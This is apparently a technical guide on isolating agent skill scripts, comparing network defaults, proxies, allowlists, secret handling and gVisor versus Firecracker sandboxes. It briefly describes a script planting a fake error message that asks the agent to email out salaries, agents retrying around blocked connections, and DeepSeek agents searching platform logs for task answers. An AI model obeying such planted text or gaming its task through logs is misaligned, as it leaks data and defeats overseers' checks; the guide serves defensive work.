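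The sandbox in OpenAI's newer Agents API, which also accepts skills, has the opposite default. According to OpenAI, it allows outbound access unless the developer disables it or restricts it to between 1 and 100 named hosts. Anthropic's defaults also vary. Its Managed Agents service runs agents in cloud containers, and the *Cloud sandbox reference* states that environments created through the API start with unrestricted networking, while those created through Claude Studio start with limited networking.

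A developer who moves an approved skill between two products of the same company may therefore give it internet access without having decided to.

### Apache Magpie's local set-up

Apache Magpie, an agent framework with its own skills, includes a way of running Claude Code for people who handle confidential material such as unpublished security reports. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains its four layers:

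1. A wrapper starts the agent without the keys in the user's environment variables.
2. A sandbox hides files outside the project from shell commands and lets those commands contact only listed hosts.
3. Permission rules stop the agent's own tools from reading certain files or running certain commands.
4. The user must confirm actions that other people will see, such as publishing code.

The sandbox and the permission rules protect some of the same files because neither is enough alone. The sandbox stops a script from opening `~/.aws/credentials` but does not affect the agent's file-reading tool, so a permission rule has to block that tool from reading the file.

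This set-up needs network access because the work depends on GitHub. The GitHub command-line program, `gh`, runs outside the sandbox so that it can use its access token. The list of permitted hosts doesn't apply to it, and the main safeguard is the user's confirmation.

| Where the skill runs | Network access by default | How the operator can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, code execution tool | None | No option |
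| Claude apps | Package sites on individual plans, none on Enterprise | Settings |
| Claude Code | The same as the user's | Turn on the sandbox |
| Managed Agents, created through the API | Unrestricted | Limit to listed hosts |
| OpenAI's hosted shell | None | List hosts for the organisation and for the request |
| OpenAI's Agents API | Unrestricted | Disable, or limit to listed hosts |
| Apache Magpie's set-up | Listed hosts, except for `gh` | Edit the list |

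### What removing the network prevents

A script with no route to other machines can't send a file to its author's server. It also can't download a second program, the most common technique among the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. And because it can't receive commands, an outsider can't control it remotely.

These protections work without having to recognise an attack, so they apply even when code is disguised or nobody has yet identified a host as hostile. They also cover behaviour that no review run triggered. For example, a script that waits until next year to steal a key still won't be able to send it anywhere.

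### What it breaks

Some skills stop working without network access. A script can't look up current prices or stock levels, file a support ticket, or deploy software to a server. A script that installs its packages on first use will fail, and so will a commercial program that checks its licence with the vendor's server whenever it starts.

When a script shows an error message, the user at least knows that something is wrong. It is worse if the script silently falls back on old data and produces a report that looks normal. The operator should therefore test each skill in the same kind of container it will later run in, and check what it does when a connection fails.

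### Harm that needs no connection

A script can still damage any file it has permission to change. On the Claude API it works on uploaded copies, so the originals are safe unless the application overwrites them with the results. A company that runs its own containers may connect a real folder instead. For such cases, Anthropic suggests an overlay filesystem, which keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer so that someone can inspect them before applying or discarding them.

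A network-free container doesn't catch wrong results either, such as a total that is too low or a paragraph missing from a contract.

The script's output can leave the container too. Whatever the script prints goes to the agent, and from there to the company that runs the agent's language model. A generated file may also contact a server later. For example, an HTML report can load content from the internet when someone opens it in a browser.

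### The container and the agent's permissions

A script's output matters most when the agent has other tools. Suppose a script in a network-free container reads a staff table and prints some salaries in a fake error message, with a request to forward the message to a support address. If the agent has an email tool and complies, the salaries leave the company even though the script never opened a network connection.

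Anthropic states on its help page about file creation that turning off the network removes the risk of a leak "entirely". This is true only if the agent has no other way to send data. Anthropic adds in a note that MCP connections keep working whatever the setting, and advises organisations to evaluate them separately.

Agents on the API often have a tool that can reach the network from outside the container. Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools run on its own servers, and code execution costs nothing extra in a request that includes either of them. A search query or a web address can contain data. Newer versions of the code execution tool also let code in the container call the request's other tools, so code that can't open a connection may still be able to reach the network through another tool.

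Developers may also give the agent a second place to run code, such as a shell on the company's own server. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes confuses the two. A command meant for the container could then run on the server, where the container's limits don't apply.

| Script's container | Agent's other tools | Where data read by the script can go |
|---|---|---|
| No network | None that can send data | The user and the model's provider |
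| No network | Email, web or MCP tools | Also anywhere those tools can send it |
| Listed hosts | None that can send data | Also the listed hosts |
| Open network | Any | Anywhere |

One remedy is to remove the email and web tools from any session that handles sensitive files. If the task needs them, the user can approve each message after seeing its full text and recipient. Managed Agents has a partial technical solution. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* explains that in limited mode, the list of permitted hosts also applies to the web search and fetch tools. But if a site is added to the list for a web search, every script in the sandbox can also reach it.

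### A report that needs exchange rates

A hypothetical skill writes a monthly sales report in dollars. Its script reads a confidential table of sales in euros and pounds and needs the current exchange rates. The company could supply the rates in three ways.

**No network, with a rates file.** A small program on the host fetches the rates each morning and saves them:

```
date,currency,usd
2026-12-04,EUR,1.10
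2026-12-04,GBP,1.30
```

The script gets a read-only copy of this file along with the sales table. On the Claude API, the company's application would upload both. The program that contacts the rate service does not receive the sales table, and the script that reads the table has no network connection.

If sales are 40,000 euros and 25,000 pounds, the report should show 44,000 + 32,500 = 76,500 dollars. A script that mistakenly divided by the rates would report about 55,594 dollars, and the container wouldn't prevent this. The company can catch the error by testing the script on a table with a known total. The script should also stop if the date in the rates file is more than a few days old.

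**A proxy with an allowlist.** A proxy is a program that passes on network requests for other programs. Here it runs on the host machine and is the container's only route to the network. Anthropic recommends connecting the container to the proxy through a Unix socket, a file that programs on the same machine use to communicate. The script sends the proxy its request for the rates. The proxy checks that the destination is on the allowlist, forwards the request, records it and returns the reply.

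In OpenAI's hosted shell, the developer can get much the same result with a few lines in the request, provided the organisation's own list includes the host:

```
"network_policy": {
  "type": "allowlist",
  "allowed_domains": ["api.rates.example"]
}
```

With an open network, the script contacts the rate service directly. If the service is down, the script can try another one that nobody listed in advance.

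| Design | What works | What can leak from the script | What the company must maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network, with a rates file | Reports in currencies the file covers | Nothing directly | The program that fetches the rates, and checks on their age |
| Proxy with an allowlist | Also rates for any date or currency the service offers | Sales data, but only to the listed host | The proxy, its list, its logs and perhaps its certificate |
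| Open network | Also other rate services | Anything in the container, to any host | Little at first, but somebody has to watch the traffic |

In all three designs, data can also leave through the script's output if the agent has a tool that can send it.

The rates file is the best choice for this report, because the company knows in advance which currencies it needs and one set of rates a day is enough. An open network would add very little that the skill needs. The proxy would make more sense if the script had to convert each sale at the rate on the date of sale and learned those dates only when it read the table. Even then, the host could supply years of past rates in a file, though at some point a connection becomes simpler.

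### Why a permitted host can receive data

Fetching exchange rates also sends out the page's address and often other details, and a malicious script could include sales figures in the request. If the rate service is honest, the figures end up in its logs, where the skill's author probably can't read them, but the company has still disclosed them to an outsider.

The risk is greater with hosts where anyone can open an account, such as code-hosting and file-storage services, because an author who can publish on a permitted host can also use it to collect data. OpenAI therefore tells developers to permit only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data, a much stricter test than whether a reputable company owns the domain.

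Even the "package managers only" option in the Claude apps arguably fails this test. Its approved domains include github.com, where anyone can publish, so data could go out even though the name suggests that the option only lets software in. The corresponding option in Managed Agents allows access to GitHub, two other code-hosting services, and registries for packages and container images.

A proxy can apply stricter rules than a list of allowed hosts. For the sales report, it could permit only requests for the rates page with a currency code and a date, and refuse uploads. To apply these rules to encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt it, so programs in the container have to trust the proxy's certificate, as with PolarProxy. Many proxies, including the one built into Claude Code's sandbox, check only the host name the program supplies. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox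 may be able to exploit this to reach hosts not on the list.

Lists also need upkeep. In OpenAI's Agents API, if a permitted site redirects a request to another host, that host needs its own entry. *Hosted Shell container cannot clone from github.com*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a container that could no longer download code from GitHub, even though github.com was on its list. The request failed at the provider's proxy before reaching GitHub.

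### Filtering commands by name

Some operators try to control network access by forbidding commands such as `curl`, which downloads and uploads files. This is easy to set up but weak, because many other programs can make the same connection. For example, a Python script can connect using Python's own libraries, and the agent's command will contain only Python and the script's name.

A rule that matches the text of a command covers only the forms its author thought of. A network filter checks every connection from the sandbox, regardless of which program made the request. For the same reason, reviewers record system calls instead of searching for commands.

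Apache Magpie calls its command rules "advisory" and treats the network allowlist as the real control. It keeps the rules because they can stop a careless agent or a crude attack with almost no overhead. They matter more for programs that run outside the sandbox, such as `gh`, because the network filter doesn't cover them.

### Keeping secrets outside the container

If the rate service requires a key, the company can keep it in the proxy, which adds it only to requests for that service. The script can then use the service without having access to the key. This is safer than putting the key in the container as an environment variable, where any script could read it.

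OpenAI's hosted shell offers this as "domain secrets". The model and the script receive a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate program replaces it with the real value when a request goes to the approved domain. This resembles SkillDetonate's markers, except that here the real key reaches its intended destination.

The method stops a script from stealing the key but not from misusing it. If the key also permits deleting records, a malicious script can delete them through the proxy without having the key itself. The company should therefore use a key that permits only what the task requires, which for the sales report is reading rates.

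A permitted host could also send the key back to the container. One example in OpenAI's guide sends a secret to a test page that repeats the headers it receives, which could return the real key unless the provider removes it from the reply. A newer copy of the guide includes an example that asks only for a status code and tells the model never to print secret values.

If no proxy is available, the operator can at least hide keys that a script doesn't need. Claude Code's sandbox has a setting that blocks access to chosen credential files and removes chosen environment variables before a command runs. Project folders also need to be checked for keys, because developers often leave them there and making a folder read-only doesn't stop a script from reading them.

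### Installing packages before the run

Package installation is one of the most common reasons for giving a container network access, but it needs the connection only once. If the container image already holds the locked packages, the skill can run without network access.

Some hosted services install packages for the customer. In OpenAI's Agents API, the developer lists the packages, and the service installs them before the agent starts. A set-up command can check that everything is in place, and the agent won't start if the check fails.

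Managed Agents also installs packages in advance. If an environment has limited networking and a list of packages, Anthropic rejects the configuration unless the developer turns on access to the package sites. That setting applies to the whole environment, so the agent can apparently still reach those sites, including GitHub, after installation.

A company can instead keep approved packages on its own server, called a mirror, and block the public sites. The operator should check whether downloads pass through the proxy. Anthropic notes that in one product they go straight to the mirror, so they don't appear in the proxy's logs.

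### Turning the expected-behaviour list into a policy

The expected-behaviour list from the review already contains most of what the operator needs. In review, a departure from the list is something to investigate. In operation, the container can refuse it. For the sales report with a rates file, the list translates as follows:

| Expected behaviour | Limit in operation |
|---|---|
| Reads the sales table and the rates file | The container holds no other data, and both files are read-only |
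| Writes one report | The script can write to one output folder and a temporary folder |
| Starts Python and nothing else | The image leaves out shells and download programs where possible |
| Contacts no host | The container has no network |
| Uses no secrets | The container has no keys in files or environment variables |

On the Claude API, the developer can apply the limits on data and secrets by choosing what to upload, and Anthropic applies the limit on the network. But the developer can't apply the limit on processes, because they can't remove programs from Anthropic's container image.

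*Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, proposes that each skill in ChatGPT have its own network policy. The sample policy lists two permitted domains and one secret, and requires the user to confirm any operation that writes data. Such a policy would help reviewers, but the organisation should treat it as a request for permissions. Otherwise the skill's author would decide what the skill may do, as with the `allowed-tools` field.

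It is hard to enforce a separate policy for each skill when several skills share a container. Anthropic says an API request can include up to 20 skills, and a network rule usually applies to the whole container. If one skill needs the rate service and another needs a ticketing system, either skill's scripts can reach both hosts. A company that wants separate policies has to run the skills in separate containers, at least when one handles sensitive data and another needs the network.

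A new policy will probably block some legitimate requests in its first weeks. Managed Agents and Claude Code both name the blocked host when they refuse a connection, so the cause is easy to find. The operator should compare the host with the skill's purpose before allowing it, because adding a host after every complaint eventually permits almost everything. The agent also shouldn't be able to get around a refusal. Anthropic states that "model behavior is not a security control" and warns that an agent may try another way after a website blocks it.

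### The case for open access

Skills that deploy software or update customer records need a network connection, though access to a short list of hosts is usually enough. A research skill that follows links from site to site can't work from such a list, because nobody knows in advance where the links lead. Anthropic accepts this as a reason for unrestricted networking, provided that the operator keeps secrets and sensitive files out of the sandbox and considers requiring approval for each command.

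The forum user argues instead that without network access, a developer who wants a ChatGPT skill to call one simple service has to build and host a separate MCP application for it. The data still leaves, but through a connection that the container's rules don't cover, and more people have to maintain more software. Strict rules can also push users to run skills somewhere less protected. If a skill fails in the company's container, an impatient employee may run it on a laptop, where it can reach the internet and the employee's own keys.

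An open network is also less dangerous when the container holds nothing confidential. A script that collects public weather records has little to steal, and using a new container for each run stops it from leaving anything for the next run. The script could still attack other computers or post unwanted material from the company's network, so the operator should keep a log and limit the traffic. Before giving such a container a customer's file, the operator should close the network or restrict it to the hosts the task needs.

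## Ordinary containers, gVisor and micro virtual machines

A script in a container without network access can still attack the kernel it shares with the host. That kernel also enforces the container's other limits, so a successful attack could remove them. An operator can accept this risk or put another kernel between the script and the host. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, does this with a program that acts as a kernel. Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, uses a micro virtual machine (microVM), which has only the few parts it needs so that it starts quickly.

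### The path of one system call

Suppose `summarise.py` opens `sales.csv`. Python makes the same `openat` call under all three systems, but a different kernel answers it.

In an **ordinary container**, the call goes to the host's kernel. A filter first checks whether the container may make this kind of call. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 kinds, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*. It has to allow `openat` because almost every program needs it. The host kernel then checks the file's permissions and opens it.

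**gVisor.** gVisor intercepts the script's system calls and passes them to the Sentry, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and serves only this sandbox. The Sentry keeps its own records of processes, memory and open files, so it can handle most calls itself. To read a file from a mounted folder, it makes its own call to the host kernel. It never forwards the script's call directly, according to an account of gVisor's use at the company Ant, published by gVisor (2021). A strict filter also limits which calls the Sentry can make to the host kernel.

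With **Firecracker**, the call goes to the guest kernel, a separate Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. If the file is already in the virtual machine's memory, the host is not involved. Otherwise the guest kernel requests blocks from a virtual disk, and the Firecracker program on the host reads them from a disk image. The host does not receive the `openat` call itself.

### What a kernel flaw would expose

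| System | Kernel that answers the script | What a flaw in that kernel can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | The host and every container on it |
| gVisor | The Sentry | That sandbox, and a tightly restricted process on the host |
| Firecracker | The guest kernel | That virtual machine |

A container escape is a vulnerability that lets a program in a container reach the host or other containers. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven from 2022 to 2024. Some were flaws in the Linux kernel, and at least one was in runc, the program that starts Docker's containers. *Aquifer* (2026) points out that a single kernel flaw can compromise every customer on a shared server.

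Under gVisor or Firecracker, an attacker who breaks the first kernel needs another flaw to reach the host. For Firecracker, that flaw would have to be in the virtual devices or in KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Anthropic therefore warns that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor.

A separate kernel also limits the damage from accidents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek runs about 3 million sandboxes a day in each of its installations. One agent there ran an ordinary text search over the whole file system, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Ordinary containers share the server's kernel, so such a crash would stop every container on the server. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so a crash should stop only the containers in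 the affected virtual machine.

### Start-up time

Moore and Zenla timed a complete container start on one machine, with the images already downloaded. Docker took 0.57 seconds, gVisor 0.68 and Firecracker 2.42. Both authors work for Edera, which sells a competing system, and each figure is an average of only five runs.

In *Nanvix*, Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) measured how long a small web program took to answer its first request. The median was 0.16 seconds under gVisor and 1.06 seconds under Firecracker. They did not test Docker, and they left out part of the network set-up, which may explain some of the difference from Moore and Zenla's results. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up time in its own older tests to Docker, so an operator who starts gVisor without Docker can save time.

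Firecracker's best-known figure, from the 2020 paper *Firecracker*, is much lower, at less than 0.125 seconds. It covers only starting the virtual machine and reaching the application's code, whereas Moore and Zenla's figure also includes setting up the container.

Firecracker can avoid most of the delay by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a running machine's memory. In the tests by Segarra and colleagues, this cut the median delay to 0.07 seconds, less than half of gVisor's.

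A script then has to load its packages, which can take longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose sandboxes run on gVisor, measured loading times for three large Python packages. Loading a package took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds if Python had to compile it first, and 1.0 to 2.8 seconds if a compiled copy already existed. Restoring a snapshot with the package already loaded took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

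This matters for the read-only containers recommended earlier, because Python can't save its compiled copies there and may have to compile the same package on every run. The operator can avoid this by compiling the packages when building the image.

### Slower files and system calls

gVisor adds almost nothing to pure calculation, because the processor runs the script's instructions directly. The extra cost comes with system calls. Anthropic's guide says simple calls take about twice as long, and that work which constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower.

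The upper end of that range may be out of date. The guide's figures are undated, and gVisor (2023) reported a change that more than doubled the speed of one basic file query. Figures from 2021 and earlier also predate Systrap, which Bogomolov (2023) introduced in *Releasing Systrap* as a faster way to intercept system calls.

Recent measurements vary with the task:

- In a healthcare company's agents, gVisor made reading files from start to finish 20% to 40% slower and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, according to *Caging the Agents* (2026). The agents waited at least 500 milliseconds for each answer from their language model, so users would hardly notice.
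- Moore and Zenla compiled the Linux kernel, which means reading and writing thousands of files. They report that Edera was 5% slower than Docker and 59% faster than gVisor. Depending on what "59% faster" means, gVisor took about 1.7 or 2.6 times as long as Docker.
- In their web-server test, where each request needs many system calls and little calculation, Docker took 15 milliseconds and gVisor 220.

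Skill scripts are often written in Python, and Google Cloud lists Python programs with many imports among file-heavy workloads. A script that imports ten packages and then adds up one column may spend most of its time on file access, which is slow in gVisor.

Firecracker avoids this overhead because the guest kernel handles system calls inside the virtual machine. In Moore and Zenla's tests, it created processes faster than Docker but ran the calculation test at half Docker's speed. They attributed the slower calculation to poor use of the four processors they had assigned to Firecracker, so this may not be a general weakness.

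### Memory

An ordinary Docker sandbox for an agent used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at peak in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026). gVisor adds a small, mostly fixed amount for the Sentry.

The 2020 Firecracker paper reports a memory overhead of under 5 MB per virtual machine. This figure excludes the memory that the guest kernel and the script use, so the total is higher. Guest kernels also keep recently read files in memory, so the host and each virtual machine may hold separate copies of the same file. Huang and colleagues cut peak memory use by 40% by letting virtual machines share one copy.

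DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. This four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to the extra memory a microVM needs, because DeepSeek uses the two kinds of sandbox for different work.

### What may not run

An ordinary container runs almost any Linux program. gVisor reimplements Linux's system calls, and some programs behave differently under it. gVisor's blog lists possible causes when a software task fails only under gVisor, including missing system-information files, differences in file behaviour, and timing problems worsened by slow system calls.

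Firecracker runs a real Linux kernel, so most of its limits come from the hardware. It needs the processor's virtualisation features, which many rented cloud servers don't provide because they are virtual machines themselves. The alternative is to rent a whole physical machine. In January 2025 that cost more than $4 an hour at Amazon, according to Moore and Zenla, while the smallest virtual server cost less than one cent an hour. gVisor with Systrap works on most Linux machines without the virtualisation features.

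On Apple computers, developers use other microVM products. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five of them on 23 capabilities that a coding agent might need. Two, including the paper's own system, passed 19, and the other three passed 12.

### A thousand short runs a day

Suppose a company's agents run short skill scripts a thousand times a day, with a new sandbox for each run. The table shows the measured start-up times multiplied by a thousand.

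| System | Moore and Zenla's figures | Segarra and colleagues' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | 9.5 minutes a day | Not tested |
| gVisor | 11.4 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Firecracker, new machine | 40.4 minutes | 17.6 minutes |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | Not tested | 1.2 minutes |

Even the largest figure is less than 3% of a day on one server. Loading one large package in each run would add 17 to 47 minutes if a compiled copy exists, far more than the two-minute difference between Docker and gVisor. If each script also spent two seconds on file-heavy work under Docker, and gVisor slowed that work as much as it slowed the kernel build, gVisor would add another 23 to 53 minutes.

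Memory would rarely be a problem if the runs were spread over the day. At five seconds each, they would occupy one sandbox for about 83 minutes in total. If 100 runs started at once, at 200 MB each, they would need about 20 GB in Docker and more in microVMs.

Hardware could cost much more than any of this. If Firecracker required a physical machine at $4 an hour, the company would pay $96 a day, or almost 10 cents per run, for a machine that sat idle most of the time. A company would avoid that expense if it already owned a suitable server, or if its cloud provider made the virtualisation features available inside ordinary virtual machines.

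Users would notice the startup delay when an agent runs several scripts one after another. Starting ten scripts this way would take about 6 seconds with Docker containers, 7 seconds with gVisor sandboxes and 24 seconds with new Firecracker machines.

### Which folders to share

A separate kernel doesn't protect a folder that the operator has shared with the script. If the folder is writable, a script under gVisor can delete the contents as easily as one in an ordinary container. The operator still has to limit mounts to those on the expected-behaviour list and make them read-only where possible.

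Anthropic lists files to remove from a code folder before mounting it, even read-only. They include `.env` files, saved Git passwords, cloud credentials, package-registry tokens and private keys ending in `.pem`. Copying only the files the script needs into a new folder is safer, because a list of exclusions can miss a sensitive file.

Some tools fail when installed in a read-only folder because they write to that folder. Sivaraman and colleagues solve this by sharing one read-only file tree among all sandboxes and giving each sandbox its own temporary layer in memory. The script can then change any file it sees, and the changes disappear when the sandbox closes.

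Sharing a host folder takes more work with Firecracker because DeepSeek's version does not support virtio-fs, a common way of sharing folders with a virtual machine. The operator can copy the input in or attach it as a disk image, then copy the results out.

### New or reused instances

As on the Claude API, reusing a sandbox suits long jobs but carries files over from one run to the next. Sivaraman and colleagues keep a sandbox open only for later requests from the same session, so leftover data can reach only that session, and they close the sandbox after a set time.

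Snapshots give much of the speed of reuse with less of the risk. Segarra and colleagues state that a snapshot is safe to share between customers only if it contains no customer code and nothing that customer code has influenced, so the operator has to take it before any customer's code runs. Each restored copy must also reseed its random number generator, or two copies could generate the same secret key.

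A snapshot that contains packages a script doesn't require can also change the script's behaviour, because some Python packages alter others when they load. The reviewer should therefore record traces from the same snapshot that the operator will use.

### Limits on memory, processes, time and output

Anthropic's sample container allows 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes. The traces from review are a better guide for a particular skill. If `csv-summary` never needed more than 150 MB or a second process, the operator can set the process limit slightly above that and leave a larger margin for memory, because real tables may be bigger.

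Output needs a limit too, including output that the platform stores outside the sandbox. One of DeepSeek's agents started a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of the output.

### Patching

All three systems require updates to the host's kernel. Ordinary containers also require updates to Docker and runc, while gVisor itself must be updated if it is used. Firecracker requires updates to both the guest kernel and the Firecracker program.

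Restoring a snapshot brings back the guest kernel and packages as they were when the operator took it, so updating the disk image alone does not update the restored machine. After each update, the operator also has to take a new snapshot and delete the old one, which is easy to forget.

Companies with many images can reduce this work by storing base images and project folders separately. DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 base images and more than 100,000 project folders in one week. DeepSeek combines the two only when a sandbox starts, so a security update to a base image requires one rebuild instead of one for every project that uses it.

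### Logs outside the sandbox

A script that can change its own logs can hide what it did. Logs can also leak information. For example, some of DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's logs inside their sandboxes for answers to the tasks they were supposed to solve. The operator should store logs where no script can read or change them.

What the host can record depends on the system:

- **Ordinary container:** a recorder in the host's kernel, like the one in SkillDetonate, sees every system call.
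- **gVisor:** the same recorder sees only the Sentry's calls. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* describes built-in trace sessions that report events in the sandbox.
- **Firecracker:** the host sees network traffic and disk requests. To record system calls, the operator needs a recorder inside the virtual machine that sends each event out at once, because a script that took over the guest kernel could alter anything stored there.

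A proxy on the host can log the network traffic that passes through it under all three systems. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives each job its own Firecracker machine and keeps a record, which an outsider can verify, of what the system allowed out.

### T-Systems' seven layers

T-Systems, a German IT company, combines several of these controls in its agent platform. T-Systems' *Skills & Code Execution* uses "skill" for a single script with a declared input and output, not for a folder with a SKILL.md file. Each run passes through seven layers:

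1. The platform checks whether the agent may run code.
2. A static scan looks for dangerous patterns, such as network calls.
3. The script runs in a new Kubernetes pod, a group of one or more containers that the platform discards afterwards.
4. A filter blocks dangerous system calls.
5. A network rule blocks outgoing connections by default.
6. Another scan searches the output for leaked credentials.
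7. A monitor looks for unusual behaviour.

A script can run for 30 seconds by default and 120 at most. The platform stops it if it uses too much memory, and cuts off its output at 1 MB.

The static scan can reject a script before it starts. The system-call filter also covers code that the scan doesn't recognise, but it can't check a script's purpose, because it has to allow reading and writing files.

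The output scan looks for credentials, so it might stop a stolen key from reaching the agent but would probably miss a list of salaries.

T-Systems names neither gVisor nor a virtual machine among the layers. If the pods are ordinary containers, a kernel flaw that the filter doesn't cover would expose the host and the other pods on it.

T-Systems advises authors to end every script with the exit status for success, even after an error, because any other status sets off an alert. This avoids false alarms from bad input, but an operator who watches only the exit status would also miss real failures.

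### Which isolation suits which skill

An ordinary container is usually enough for a script that a company wrote and reviewed itself. The most likely harm is that the script wrongly changes a file it is allowed to change, and a separate kernel wouldn't prevent that. Read-only folders, backups and tight limits help more. For very short scripts on a developer's computer, even a container may be slow. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) restricts a single process with Linux kernel features and adds only about 5 milliseconds, but it doesn't protect against kernel flaws. Wang works for the company behind it.

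gVisor is a sensible default for a third-party script, because review can't rule out hidden behaviour and gVisor adds little start-up time. If the script fails under gVisor or uses files heavily, Firecracker is better. A company that can use neither could run third-party skills in ordinary containers inside a separate virtual machine, so that a script that escaped its container would not reach the company's other systems.

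If a script handles several customers' data, the operator should run it once for each customer, with only that customer's files, and give each customer a separate microVM. If that takes too much memory, the operator can run many containers inside one virtual machine per customer, which Segarra and colleagues describe as common. They warn against letting different customers' virtual machines share a processor core or merged memory, because one customer could then infer another's data from small differences in timing.

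None of this helps if the script needs all the customers' data at once, for example to calculate an average across them. The data are then in the same sandbox, and the script can mix them up or put one customer's figures in another's report, whatever kernel the operator chooses. To reduce the harm, the operator can remove names and unneeded columns before the run and have a separate program check the output before any customer receives it.
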